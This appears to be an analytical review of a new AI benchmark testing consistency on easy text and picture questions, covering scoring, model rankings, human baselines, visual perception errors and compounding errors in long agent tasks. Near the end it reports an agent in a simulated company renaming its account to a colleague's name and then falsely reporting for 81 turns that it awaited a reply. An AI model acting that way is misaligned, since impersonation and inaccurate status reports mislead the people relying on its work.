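A wrong reference answer would do more damage than an occasional slip by the grader, because it counts against a model on every attempt. Most of the prompts that Astra failed were ones it failed every time. Human raters tried only the seeds, so the variants rely on the authors' own review of the questions and Fable's check to catch wrong answers. Astra's 11 unsolved prompts are therefore the ones most worth rechecking, though this doesn't make it likely that their reference answers are wrong.

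### Is all-or-nothing scoring too harsh?

Small error rates lower the strict score sharply. A model with a 99% chance of getting each answer right would score 85% on family pass^4, while a 98% chance would give 72% and a 97% chance 61%. Multiplying the prompts' scores also loses information, because a model that always solves three of the four prompts in every family but never the fourth gets 0, the same as a model that never solves any.

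The choice of questions makes the scoring harsher still. The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once in a trial, and they had used a similar rule for the seeds. Each of the four questions in a family is therefore one that some model has failed, and a single error on any of them loses most of the credit.

The number 16 is also arbitrary. Few people ask a chatbot the same thing four times and then do the same with three similar questions. The number of attempts can change the ranking, since each extra attempt lowers the scores of models with scattered errors the most. The models in fifth and sixth place on family pass^4 are in the opposite order on pass@1.

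One argument for the strict score is that it separates the best models more clearly. The top five are within 2.2 points of each other on pass@1 and within 11.9 points on family pass^4. The margins of error grow too, from 1.5 points to 4.3 for Astra and from 1.7 to 6.4 for Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place. But they grow only about three- or fourfold, while the spread between the models grows more than fivefold, so the strict score does separate the models better, though by less than the raw scores suggest.

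A better argument is that HFE is meant to measure whether people can count on a model for a kind of task, and one correct answer to one version of a question is poor evidence of that. Asking for four attempts at each prompt instead of one lowered Astra's score by less than a point. With a single attempt at each, it would have solved all four prompts in about 93% of families. Almost all of the points it lost came from having to solve every variant of a question.

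Whether that is fair depends on how alike the variants are. The paper prints one family in full, the one with the neon sign. In the seed, the model must name the color of the second letter of every word. In the variants, it must name the color of the third letter of each word, of every vowel, and of the second consonant of every word. Anyone who could do one could surely do the others, but picking out consonants is an extra step. On average the variants do not seem much harder. Kelly and colleagues found that for each of the 12 best models, pass^4 on seeds and on variants differed by at most 4.5 points.

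All-or-nothing scoring therefore suits a test meant to find weak spots in skills a model is supposed to have. It is a bad way to estimate how many of a model's answers will be wrong. Pass@1 is better for that, although both scores on HFE come from questions that the authors picked because models failed them.

### How new is the method?

Humanity's First Exam (HFE) claims to be the first test to combine repeated attempts with variants, but only for basic tasks in text and pictures. Without those limits, the claim would be doubtful, because Yao and colleagues' pass^k score already covered both repetition and rewording. They ran each customer service task several times, and the simulated customer's wording changed from run to run. However, they left those changes to chance, while HFE uses deliberately designed variants. Yao and colleagues' tasks were also long text conversations with tools and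 company rules.

Other work shares some of these features. Kelly and colleagues cite ObviousBench, a benchmark from July 2026, for its simple tasks and for measuring consistency over repeated runs. They cite the Apple researchers who altered simple word problems, among others, for work on variants. They do not cite Dong and colleagues, who scored models on groups of similar prompts in 2025 but tested only how well they followed instructions. None of these appears to combine repeated attempts and designed variants on easy questions in both text and pictures, so the claim is probably correct as worded. The formulas are not new. Family pass^4 is the 2024 measure calculated for each of four related prompts, with the four results multiplied together.

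## How did the models score, and how do people compare?

In the first round, scores on family pass^4 ranged from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for the weakest model. Kelly and colleagues give the same range for a smaller group of 12 models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the weakest model came from one of the three best-known developers. The round included both flagship models and cheaper, faster ones, which probably explains much of the spread.

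| Model | Company | Pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Family Reliability Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 97.3% | 85–92% | 8–15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 96.8% | 82–88% | 12–18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 95.6–96.8% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | – | 73.7% | 25–26 |
| Weakest of the 18 | – | – | 18.6% | 80.1 |

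The ranges in the table are inferences from other figures. The paper gives the five best models' average on family pass^4 as 85.8% (Rojas prints 85.6%). Given the scores of first-placed Astra and fifth-placed Carbon, the three models ranked between them must average about 85.4%. Sol came second, so it scored at least that much and no more than Astra. The same reasoning puts Neon, in third place, between 82% and 88%. All five solved every family at least once, so each model's gap is 100 minus its main score.

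Google's models have improved a lot within the year. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.6% and Carbon scored 80.5%. Part of that difference comes from how Google DeepMind chose the questions in May and June, when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help. A seed could enter the test because Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed it, so the test has disproportionately many questions that this model gets wrong.

### What 92.4% means

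Astra's 92.4% is a share of families, not of answers. The summary above Faisal's article confuses the two when it says that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". Astra failed on 2.2% of its attempts.

Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news item, makes a larger error in the same direction. It repeats The Decoder's statement that even Astra can't answer correctly 16 times in a row. Astra did so in the great majority of families, but no model, including Astra, did so in all of them.

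On single attempts the leaders were almost level. Against Astra's 73 wrong answers, Sol had about 88 and Neon about 104.

### Which leads are real?

One family is worth about 0.7 points, so a three-point lead comes from only four families. Whether that lead would hold on a new set of questions depends on the margins of error, which are 4.3 points for Astra and 6.4 for Carbon. The standard formula for a proportion gives a margin of about 7.4 points for Fable.

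For the difference between two models, a cautious estimate combines their margins as √(a² + b²):

- Astra leads Fable by 18.7 points, with a margin of about 8.6.
- Astra leads Carbon by 11.9 points, with a margin of about 7.7.
- Carbon leads Fable by 6.8 points, with a margin of about 9.8.

Astra is therefore almost certainly more consistent than Fable on questions like these, and very probably more consistent than Carbon. Carbon's lead over Fable could be luck.

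The estimate is cautious because it treats the two scores as independent, even though all the models answered the same families. The difference between the scores depends on how many families one model solves and the other fails.

Astra's three-point lead would be the strongest evidence that it is better if Sol failed every family that Astra fails, plus four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, each of those four families would be as likely to go against Astra as against Sol, and all four would go against the same model one time in eight. Researchers usually call a difference real only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. To meet that standard, Astra would have to pass six families that Sol fails and fail none that Sol passes, which is a lead of 4.4 points.

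Astra leads Sol by between zero and seven points, and Rojas describes Sol as close behind. Even a seven-point lead would be in doubt under the cautious method, so the order of these two OpenAI models is unsettled. The order of Sol and Neon is also unsettled because their possible scores overlap.

Carbon leads Fable by about nine families, but how convincing that lead is depends on which families each model solved. It would be convincing if Carbon solved nine families that Fable failed, and Fable solved none that Carbon failed. But Carbon might have solved 19 that Fable failed, while Fable solved ten that Carbon failed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

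The highest of 18 uncertain scores probably reflects some luck as well as ability, so Astra would be more likely to score slightly below 92.4% on a new set of families than slightly above it. Testing more families would resolve more of these uncertainties, but slowly, because halving the margins of error takes four times as many.

### Changes since the launch

Kaggle keeps a live leaderboard for the test. On 28 November, Faisal found the models ranked in the same order as in the launch report, and on 4 December Rojas still listed Astra, Sol and Neon in the first three places.

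New models could change the rankings, and Rojas warns that they can also move as companies adjust how much their models think before answering. Each company defines its own levels of reasoning effort, so one model's top setting may involve far more computation than another's.

The published order may not hold for someone who uses one of these models at a lower thinking setting because it is faster or cheaper. The top five are within 11.9 points of each other, or about 16 families, and Sol could drop from second place to fifth if a lower setting made it fail seven or eight more. Extra thinking helps much more on text than on pictures, so most of the change would probably come from the 57 text families.

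Price is another reason not to read too much into the ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Astra's price. (A token is a word or part of one.) On single attempts, Sol made about 15 more errors than Astra in more than 3,000 answers. For a lot of simple work, the lower price would be worth the extra errors.

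### A general index has a different leader

The same article ranks models on a much broader index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published a week before Humanity's First Exam came out. Claude Fable 5.2 leads, followed by Astra with about 62 points, Carbon with 60, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 and Sol with 57.

Fable, the best model on the general index, is nearly 19 points behind Astra on HFE and also behind both of Google's Gemini 4 models. Sol is three points behind Carbon on the index but at least five ahead of it on HFE.

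The two rankings measure very different work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations behind the index, which cover knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. One tests physics reasoning, and another has the model carry out scientific research on a computer. A model can improve a lot at tasks like these without getting better at easy ones such as counting mugs.

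HFE also relies heavily on pictures, and Fable may be weaker with pictures than with text. Other results from Artificial Analysis give this idea only mixed support. In an early version of a robotics test, which measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, Astra scored 79, Sol 78 and Fable 75. That is the same order as on HFE, though the scores are close. When human graders rated interactive 3D scenes the models had built, Astra again came first, but Fable was ahead of Sol.

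Fable does not lead every broad benchmark either, so even among these, which model is best depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering.

First place on HFE also doesn't mean Astra is reliable on every kind of question. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question, and gives a rate of 59% for Astra and 55% for Sol at their highest settings. HFE doesn't measure this, because its questions have answers that a model can work out from the prompt, and a model that admits it isn't sure gets no more credit than one that guesses wrong. Astra's score is therefore informative for someone who wants to know how many mugs are in a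 photo, but not for someone who wants the date of an obscure battle.

### Google's double role

Google DeepMind wrote the questions, ran the models, used a Google model as the grader and published the results. Two OpenAI models finished ahead of Google's best. This was the first round, so Google had no earlier lead, contrary to Rojas's statement that it "lost its lead".

A rival's first place makes it hard to believe that Google rigged the test, since a company that did so would presumably have put itself on top. The test could still favor Google's models, if the rival was far enough ahead to come first anyway. The known risks would affect the scores of Google's models in opposite ways. The panel that helped choose the questions may have made them slightly harder for those models, while a Google grader may score them slightly more generously.

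Google also did fairly well in the round, with Neon and Carbon finishing third and fifth, both ahead of the model that leads Artificial Analysis' index. Companies have more reason to publish a test when their products do respectably on it, so publishing this one is weaker evidence of Google's good faith than publishing a test on which its models did badly would be.

Google DeepMind's double role matters more for future rounds than for this one. It has all 544 questions and their answers, while other companies can see only the 112 public ones. It could benefit from this without training a model on the private questions. For example, if its engineers noticed that Neon often lost track of a path through a picture, they could collect more training examples of following paths. They could also run two versions of the next Gemini on HFE and release the one that did better. Gemini's scores would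 then rise faster than its reliability on easy questions. There is no evidence that Google has done this. But if a Gemini model overtakes Astra next year, outsiders should want to see the result repeated on questions that Google has never had.

Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. In general, a double-blind evaluation hides the tester's questions from the company that owns the model, and hides the model from the tester. This helps when the two sides don't trust each other, but it can't help when Google tests Gemini on HFE, because Google is both the tester and the model's owner. For the method to help there, an outside organization would have to write or hold at least some of the questions.

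### How people did

Human raters tried the original question in each family and, on average, did worse than the best models. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, whereas the top five models all had a pass@1 of about 96% or more. At these rates, a person who answered all 136 original questions once would get 12 or 13 wrong, and Astra would get about three.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the models were also scored on the variants, which the raters never saw. This probably matters little, since the best models did about as well on variants as on seeds.

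The average rater scored below the best models, even though the selection of questions should have favored people. At least three of four raters had to get each seed right, and at least one AI model had to get it wrong.

The three-out-of-four rule also means that the raters' average could not have been lower than 75%. If exactly four people answered each of the 136 seeds, they gave 544 answers, 494 right and 50 wrong. The rule allows at most one wrong answer per seed, so 50 seeds, more than a third of the total, had one wrong answer and the other 86 had none.

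Four raters are also too few to show that a question is easy for people in general. A question that 80% of people can answer has an 82% chance of passing the rule, and one that only half can answer still has a 31% chance. Some seeds probably passed because the four people who tried them happened to do well, so a new group of raters would probably score a little under 90.8%.

Judging by the raters' results, the seeds meet the paper's modest target of tasks that most people can complete. The headline of Faisal's article goes further with "the Easiest Questions", which suggests that almost nobody would get one wrong, and the results don't support that.

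Still, people can get easy questions wrong. The rater may have hurried, or the wording may have been unclear. Someone who counts five mugs instead of four would usually see the mistake once someone else pointed it out. The questions can be easy in this sense even if people who answer them quickly, once, get one in eleven wrong.

People's errors also differed from Astra's in a way the averages don't show. No seed had more than one wrong rater, so a vote among the four would have given the right answer every time. This is partly because the rule removed any seed on which two or more raters failed. Astra, however, failed 11 prompts on all six attempts, so voting would not have helped on those, and asking it again would not have fixed most of its errors.

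### Why there is no human score on the main measure

The raters' 90.8% corresponds to pass@1 and can't be converted into a family pass^4. Measuring that would have required the same people to answer the variants too, and to answer every question several times. Their family pass^4 would depend on why they made mistakes.

If each answer had an independent 9.2% chance of being wrong, a person would get all 16 answers right in about 21% of families (0.908¹⁶), close to the weakest model's score. If people always got the same prompts wrong, but their failures on different prompts were unrelated, the figure would be 68% (0.908⁴). If a person who could solve one question in a family could always solve the other three, it would be 90.8%.

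The average rater would have scored at most 90.8%, because nobody can get all 16 answers right without getting the seed right the first time. That is just under Astra's 92.4%, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and people who had more time or a reason to be careful might do better. Even so, it is not safe to assume that humans would get 100% on this test, and a chart that drew a human line at the top would be misleading.

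A human score would be hard to measure properly. A model starts each attempt with no memory of the last one, but a person who sees the same picture four times in an afternoon will repeat the first answer, so the attempts would have to be days or weeks apart. Taking the whole test four times would also require 2,176 answers from each person, or about 12 hours at 20 seconds per answer. A study with a few dozen families and a larger group of people could be enough to show whether people's errors are mostly slips, which a second look can fix, or whether some people, like Astra, get particular easy questions wrong every time.

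## Where do the failures come from, and does more thinking help?

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam (HFE) to errors of visual perception. Rojas reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%. Other visual errors, which probably include misread colors and words, account for another 19%.

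Visual errors are common partly because 58% of the prompts contain a picture, but also because pictures are harder than text. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers and can only occur on prompts with pictures, so the text-only prompts, 42% of the test, produced at most 27% of the wrong answers. Prompts with pictures therefore led to at least about twice as many errors per prompt as text-only ones (73/58 against 27/42). The ratio is higher if some of the 27% also occurred on picture prompts, for instance when a model saw the neon sign correctly but named the color of the wrong letter.

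The 27% includes every error on the text-only prompts. Of the 57 text-only families, 21 belong to Constraint Satisfaction or to Algorithmic and Symbolic Execution, so ignored instructions and misapplied rules probably make up a good part of the 27%.

If the breakdown pools all 18 models, it mostly reflects the weaker models' errors. The five best models gave only about 500 of the roughly 6,000 wrong answers, so their mix of errors could be quite different.

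Faisal writes that most failures come from vision rather than reasoning. It is hard to tell from a wrong answer alone which of the two failed, since even the neon sign question involves both.

Wang (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated perception errors from reasoning errors using puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few pictures. In one condition, a model received the pictures directly. In the other, a model first described each picture in words, and the reasoning then used only the descriptions. The comparison showed that perception was the main reason for poor scores, and a manual check of the models' written reasoning traced about 80% of failures to it. Since perception caused most failures even on these puzzles, which are a classic test of abstract reasoning, it plausibly does so on HFE too, where the reasoning is much easier.

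### Why thinking helps more with text

Kelly and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they use more computation to reason before answering. Extra reasoning brought "far smaller gains" on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks.

When a question is in text, a model can reread its exact words at every step. If a user asks for a sentence about snow without "white" or "cold", the model can write a draft, check each word and replace any that break the rule. To count the letters in a word, it can spell the word out first. These easy steps catch errors that a quick answer would contain.

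Before a picture reaches the language model, a separate network called a vision encoder usually divides it into small squares, often around 16 pixels wide, and turns each square into a list of numbers. The language model works only from these numbers. Companies publish few details about their leading models, and some may work differently. What the numbers record depends on how the company trained the encoder. Many encoders learn from pictures paired with captions, and a caption like "coffee mugs on a café table" teaches an encoder to record that there are mugs, but not how many there are or which ones are steaming.

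If the numbers representing one mug don't capture a faint wisp of steam, more reasoning can't recover it. The model can list the mugs, check the list and add correctly, and still give the wrong total.

Extra thinking may also have increased the share of errors that are visual. HFE's main results come from the highest effort setting tested, where extra thinking had presumably already prevented many text errors. Suppose a model on a low setting makes 100 text errors and 100 visual errors. If more thinking removes two thirds of the text errors and a tenth of the visual ones, 33 text errors and 90 visual errors remain. Visual errors have then risen from 50% to 73% of the total, even though there are fewer of them. At low effort, text errors therefore probably make up a larger share of the total than HFE's breakdown suggests.

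### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how thinking affects visual tasks. It tested 25 models on 522 questions about 288 pictures and 234 video clips. The data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian released the benchmark in October 2026. It is unrelated to HFE, despite the similar name.

Its questions ask about things that a scene implies but doesn't show. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives six examples. One shows a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would, in the gaps already there. Another shows a striped flag and asks which way the wind is blowing, which is toward the camera.

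Guo and colleagues would probably have rejected HFE's question about the steaming mugs, because its answer is in plain view. They excluded any question that relied on visual recognition alone, including any that a sharp close-up of the right spot would answer, as well as questions that required calculation or expert knowledge. Human reviewers checked each question in three rounds and had to agree on the answer, which cut 3,466 candidates to 522. Guo and colleagues describe selecting questions through these reviews, not by whether a model failed, so their process didn't push scores down the way HFE's did.

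The scores are nevertheless much lower. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right, and most models got less than 40%. Twenty people averaged 93.1%. They said they were unsure about 63 of the questions, but still got 85.7% of those right.

HFE tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version than the one tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Versions can differ a lot. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%. The two tests together therefore don't show that Astra is nearly perfect at seeing but poor at understanding what it sees.

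Guo and colleagues ran three models at several levels of reasoning effort and published the results for 11 types of question. GPT-6 Astra's average score across the 11 types rose from about 40% at medium effort to 49% at maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gained only about one point between their lowest and highest levels. On questions about whether something is within reach, Astra scored 22% at both medium and maximum effort.

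Some scores fell as effort rose, such as Astra's, which dropped 14 points between two effort levels on questions about what happened before the picture. Guo and colleagues take such drops as evidence that deliberate reasoning is not what these questions mainly need. But the question types average fewer than 50 questions each, so a change of that size could be chance. The small average gains for Claude and Gemini are better evidence for their view. Astra's nine-point gain counts against a strong version of it, because it shows that thinking can help with some visual questions.

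A less controlled comparison between two models suggests the same conclusion. Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 10,407 reasoning tokens per question and scored 41.6%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash used 1,858 and scored 39.8%.

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to "latent inference" (failing to infer something the picture doesn't show) and only 5% to faulty logic. Perception can lead even on a test that excludes purely perceptual questions, because a viewer can't infer the wind's direction, for example, without first seeing how the flag lies. They also define perception broadly, to include judging size, distance and which way something faces. Errors in these judgments resemble the errors of position and direction that are most common on HFE.

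When at least five models failed a question, typically about 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Models from different companies therefore share many of their visual weaknesses, as one would expect if they convert pictures in similar ways. This overlap also makes it slightly less likely that the choice of models in HFE's early trial skewed the ranking, at least on picture questions.

Another language model, Claude Opus 5, graded the answers. Guo and colleagues checked its grading by having models from OpenAI and Google regrade five models' answers. The three graders agreed on over 95% of answers, and Claude didn't favor itself.

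### Looking at the picture again

If the encoder loses details, examining part of the image more closely should help more than further reasoning. If a program crops one mug from the picture and enlarges it to four times its width and height, the mug covers 16 times as many of the encoder's squares, and steam that was too faint to register may become visible. Scale AI calls this "thinking with images" rather than "thinking about images". HFE doesn't allow it, because models taking the test can't run code.

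Guo and colleagues ran models on 388 of their questions inside Claude Code and Codex, two programs that let a model work in many steps and use tools. Scores rose for all four combinations of program and model. Claude Opus 5 went from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. The two models in Codex gained 4.9 and 7.5 points.

Across all four, the number of failures fell from 944 to 759. The table shows the most common causes.

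| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed a decisive visual cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misjudged which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 |

The tools helped with everything in the table except depth. A person standing behind a lamppost can appear to be touching it, and enlarging the picture doesn't make it easier to tell whether they are. The picture already contains the necessary detail, but the model doesn't correctly represent the space shown.

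Some of the improvement may have come from extra thinking. The models used more than 42,000 reasoning tokens per question in Claude Code, compared with about 3,000 outside it. But one model in Codex gained 4.9 points with 2,040 tokens per question, fewer than any OpenAI model used without tools. So tools can help even when a model thinks no longer than usual.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that models recognize a picture and match it with familiar concepts instead of actively searching it for the evidence a question requires. They blame this, rather than lost detail, for the failures. On this account, a model might miscount the mugs because it recognizes a table full of steaming coffee and never checks each mug. The table above gives the idea some support, since missed cues fell by 29% once models could inspect the pictures.

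More searching isn't always better, though. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images and let them run code and inspect the images with tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same, 60% and 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. Models often got questions wrong even after inspecting the images at length. Guo and colleagues also found that models with tools sometimes abandoned a correct first reading, and that failed attempts took more steps than successful ones.

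Some visual tasks may also be hard to solve in words. *BabyVision* (2026) tests models on 388 questions about basic visual skills that children aged 3 to 12 have, such as telling shapes apart and following something through a picture. It found that many of the tasks are easiest to solve by drawing, and it includes a second version in which models answer with an image. A child can follow one string through a tangle with a finger. A model working in words has to describe each bend and crossing, and a vague description of one crossing can put it on the wrong string. This could help explain why errors of position, direction and path are the largest group on HFE, and why written reasoning does little to reduce them.

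Lost detail, poor searching and reasoning in words can all contribute to the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies. A sharper encoder would help a model detect faint steam but wouldn't make it check every mug.

### Repeated questions and altered questions

When a model gives different answers to the same prompt, a user can often get around this by asking several times and taking the most common answer. That doesn't work when a change to the wording or the picture makes the model wrong every time.

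Researchers have studied altered questions mostly in text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts the alterations into families, including paraphrases, misspellings, irrelevant padding and added instructions that contradict the task. All of these leave the correct answer unchanged, so a model that answers only the original correctly is inconsistent.

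HFE's variants are looser than this because they can also change the correct answer. A model that can name the colors of the second letters on the neon sign but not the colors of the vowels has failed at a task very similar to one it can do, but it has not contradicted itself.

Kelly and colleagues cite three works on altered questions, including the Apple study, described earlier, of word problems with irrelevant details. Newer research shows that rewording questions still affects models even when the meaning stays the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) changed either the words or the sentence structure of benchmark questions. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, changing the words lowered the scores of 22 out of 23 models by more than chance could plausibly explain. On a reading comprehension test, scores fell by an average of 3.4 points when the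 words changed and 2.7 points when the sentence structure changed.

The rankings changed as well. On the reading test, new wording moved GPT-4.1 Nano from eighth place to twelfth, and new sentence structure moved GPT-OSS-120b from fourteenth to ninth. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

*Brittlebench* (2026) compares leading commercial models with models whose weights anyone can download. The commercial models had higher average scores, but altering the prompts lowered both groups' scores by about the same number of points. An equal drop is arguably worse for the better model, because going from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors, while going from 70% to 65% increases it by only a sixth.

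HFE's variants don't have this effect on average, since the best models did about as well on them as on the seeds. One likely reason is that the authors wrote both the seeds and the variants for this test, so models hadn't seen either in training. MMLU has been public for years, so a model may have seen its original questions in training, and rewording them takes away that advantage.

### Unused ability or lucky guesses?

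Kelly and colleagues think models are able to do easy tasks but don't always use that ability. They base this view largely on family pass@4, on which a model can score highly by guessing.

A single correct answer is weaker evidence of ability when the answer is easy to guess. To answer the neon sign question, a model has to name the colors of five letters in order. If each letter could be any of six colors, a random guess would have a 1 in 7,776 chance of being right, so one correct answer is strong evidence of ability. For the mug question, perhaps only 3, 4, 5 and 6 are plausible answers. A model that picked one of these at random would have a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

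The same random guesser would get at least five out of six attempts right on only about one prompt in 200. A model that succeeds that often on a prompt like this is almost certainly detecting something relevant in the picture, while a model that succeeds only once may be guessing.

Lost detail can look the same as unused ability. Suppose the encoder's numbers leave it unclear whether a picture contains four mugs or five. The model might then guess, answering "4" on half of its attempts and "5" on the other half. Its pass@4 would be about 94%, which would wrongly suggest that it can count the mugs but doesn't always do so.

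One way to measure guessing is to remove the picture. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their questions without the pictures and videos, and its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. It got only four of the 522 questions right on all three attempts, and its successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers. The same test on HFE would show how many of its picture questions a model can guess correctly without the picture. It would not detect guesses made after seeing the picture, like the one between four mugs and five.

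If a model has an ability but sometimes slips, its most common answer to a question should usually be correct. For GPT-6.2 Astra, taking the most common of six answers would hardly change the share of correct answers, so random slips explain almost none of its errors.

Yet Astra doesn't lack the general skills either. In the nine families that contain its persistent failures, it solved the other 24 prompts on every attempt. A model that can follow a path through three pictures but never through a fourth has the ability in any ordinary sense, and fails because of something about the fourth picture. Lost visual detail would produce this pattern, because the encoder gives the model the same incomplete information each time. So for Astra, Kelly and colleagues are right that the ability is mostly there.

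Other models are less consistent. On questions about scientific images, Artificial Analysis found that models solved similar numbers of questions at least once in three attempts, and the top scorers stood out by solving the same questions each time. The best, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 of the 161 questions right on all three attempts. Here, too, lucky guesses probably raise the number of questions solved at least once, especially for the weaker models.

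Consistency alone is weak evidence that an answer is correct. On each of Elorian's six example questions, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. On the flag question, for example, they answered that the wind was blowing from right to left. A user who checked one model's answer by asking another would have been wrongly reassured. Elorian presumably chose these examples because they are striking, so they don't show how common such agreement is.

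Google DeepMind could learn more about the causes by rerunning the failed prompts with an enlarged view of the relevant part of the picture and then, if that didn't work, with an accurate description in words. A model that succeeds with the enlarged view had probably missed a detail. One that needs the description could see the detail but misinterpreted it, and one that fails even with the description has a problem with reasoning.

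## Does inconsistency on easy questions matter for longer work?

GPT-6.2 Astra gave about one wrong answer in 45 on HFE. That error rate is tolerable when a person asks one question at a time and reads each answer. But many companies now use models as agents. An agent takes an action with a tool, such as looking up an order or sending an email, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Small error rates compound over that many steps. If each step independently has the same chance p of success, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing N steps without a mistake is pᴺ.

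If errors are independent and an agent gets each step right 97.8% of the time, which is Astra's pass@1, its chance of making no mistakes falls to half after about 31 steps and to 11% after 100. At 99% per step, it falls to half after 69 steps. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, an agent would have to make no more than one error in about 950 steps on average.

The 31-step figure is an illustration, not a forecast for Astra. HFE uses questions that models had failed, and most steps in an ordinary job, such as opening a file, are probably easier to get right. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, that nobody corrects them and that a single mistake ruins the job. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this kind of compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", meaning a baseline to compare real results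 with.

### Errors cluster

Astra's errors on HFE come almost entirely from a dozen prompts that it always or nearly always fails. Suppose a job consists of 31 different HFE prompts, and Astra does the same job every day. The formula predicts that about half the days will be free of mistakes. But because Astra's errors are so clustered, about half of such jobs would go well nearly every day and the rest would go wrong nearly every day. A company could tell which kind of job it had by running it a few times.

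That only works if the job stays the same. An agent that counts stock in new photographs every day can fail on any of them, and the failures look random to its user.

Agents' results cluster too. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, runs many of its tasks repeatedly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that the runs of a task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous.

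Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that a constant risk per minute of human working time could explain METR's data. Each agent would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord changed his view, concluding that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Agents would then succeed at long tasks more often than a constant risk implies.

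Zhao shows that this kind of data cannot settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 50 tasks each have a 50% risk of failure per hour and another 50 each have a 2% risk. In the first hour, 26% of the tasks fail, followed by 18% of the remaining tasks in the second hour and 12% in the third. The overall failure rate falls because the riskier tasks tend to fail first, even though the hourly risk for each task stays the same.

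Zhao then tested two openly available models on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Both versions began with the same steps, but the longer one had twice as many in total. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those first steps in the longer version. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. Models may therefore make more errors on the same operations in a long job than their error rate on short, separate questions suggests.

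Two other studies also found that models do worse on long tasks than the simple formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) ran ten models through 23,392 attempts and found that success fell faster with task length than independent errors would explain, because agents that took a wrong approach kept following it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Part of that decline may be due to an early mistake causing errors in later steps that depend on it. These later errors make it harder to recover, but they do not change the chance of a perfect run, because the first mistake has already ruled that out.

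### Can agents repair their mistakes?

An agent that checks its work can take many more steps before its chance of a correct result falls to half. At Astra's error rate of 2.2%, this happens after 31 steps. If the agent finds and fixes half of its mistakes, the error rate falls to 1.1% and it happens after 63 steps. If the agent fixes nine in ten, it happens after about 315.

Agents often miss the chance to correct a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Anthropic's Claude to trace the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

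They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Finding the right name in a staff directory is about as easy as counting mugs, but this mistake made the agent fail the whole job.

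Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so they left out every case in which an agent noticed its mistake, fixed it and succeeded. Their percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents recover overall.

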